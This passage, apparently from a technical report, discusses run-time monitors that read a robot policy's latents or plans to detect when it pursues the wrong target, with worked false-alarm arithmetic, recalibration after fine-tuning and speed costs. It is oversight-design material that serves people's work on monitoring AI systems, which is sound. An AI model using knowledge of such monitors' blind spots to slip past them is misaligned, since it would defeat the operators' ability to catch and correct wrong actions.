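A run-time monitor checks whether the policy is pursuing the instructed target before the arm moves. It reads out the pursued target from a plan or from the latents of the first action chunk. A separate program should extract the instructed target from the user's original words, because if both targets came from the backbone, a misread instruction could affect both and go unnoticed. The monitor raises an alarm when the readout gives the instructed target too low a probability.

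The monitor should also compare the plan with the action chunk the robot is about to carry out. *Do What You Say* attributes most failures to the step from plan to action, and checking the plan against the request would miss those failures.

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of episodes with a wrong target, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of correct episodes that trigger an alarm. The probability that an alarm is right is

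P(wrong target | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the robot pursues the wrong target in 2% of episodes, and the monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 episodes, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Right target | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or about 28%, are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.9% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.2% for 90% to be correct.

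In a stress test where wrong targets were as common as in Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials of pi-0.5 with changed instructions (86.5%), more than 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. Developers should therefore report detection and false-alarm rates separately, and calculate how reliable alarms would be under the conditions in which the robot will be used.

Repeated readings add false alarms. If the monitor checks a new chunk every 0.4 seconds during a ten-second task, it takes 25 readings. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 72% of correct episodes would have at least one false alarm. Successive readings are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the developer still has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per episode rather than per reading.

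A second check can reduce false alarms. If another monitor with the same error rates independently examined each of the 680 alarms, about 88% of the alarms it confirmed would be right, and the pair would still catch about 90% of wrong targets. But two probes on the same latents wouldn't be independent. A better second check might extrapolate the planned movement to determine which object it approaches.

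The 95% and 5% are assumptions, and no experiment described so far has measured such rates in ordinary use. The closest result is the comparison of prefixes in pi-0.5, which covered only runs where the robot had switched to another known task.

### Recalibration after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a policy encodes the goal, so the developer has to measure the monitor's error rates again after each update. For this, the developer needs a fixed set of test scenes with changed instructions and moved objects, labelled by where the arm went. The developer can refit the readout on some of these scenes and test it on the others, with the usual probe controls.

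With 200 wrong-target runs, a detection rate near 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. If wrong targets occur in 2% of ordinary episodes, collecting 200 such runs takes about 10,000 episodes. Changing the instructions produces them much faster, but the resulting errors may differ from those that occur in use.

Freezing part of the network can keep an old readout valid, but the developer still has to repeat the edit test. Fast-ThinkAct freezes its vision-language model while the action model learns. A readout of the frozen model's latents therefore remains valid, but the action model may start to use the plan differently.

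DIAL has a practical advantage because a readout that locates objects in ordinary images might also work on its predicted states, which are trained to match the features of a frozen vision encoder. Errors in the predictions could still make the readout wrong, and it would need recalibration if the encoder were fine-tuned, which Chen, Ge and colleagues plan to try. With PAIR, a readout is less likely to carry over between real-robot tasks, because Feng and colleagues train a new autoencoder for each one.

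### Costs in speed and performance

The most readable plans tend to be the slowest. ThinkAct, which writes out its reasoning, takes 7.5 seconds per decision with seven billion parameters and 5.7 seconds with three billion. Fast-ThinkAct takes 0.8 seconds with three billion, so most of the speedup comes from replacing the written reasoning rather than from using a smaller model. It also averages 89.7% on LIBERO, compared with 83.1% for the three-billion-parameter ThinkAct. A linear probe on existing latents would add almost no computing time.

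DIAL and PAIR both use a more structured interface and outperformed the policies they were compared with, so the published results don't suggest that such an interface has to reduce performance. But their developers designed them to raise success rates, and might not have published versions that lowered them. An interface chosen purely for readability could still reduce performance.

False alarms also take up people's time. If a person needs 30 seconds to deal with each of the 680 alarms in the example, catching 190 wrong targets in 10,000 episodes takes almost six hours. That may be worthwhile for a robot that handles medicines, but probably not for one that sorts empty cans.
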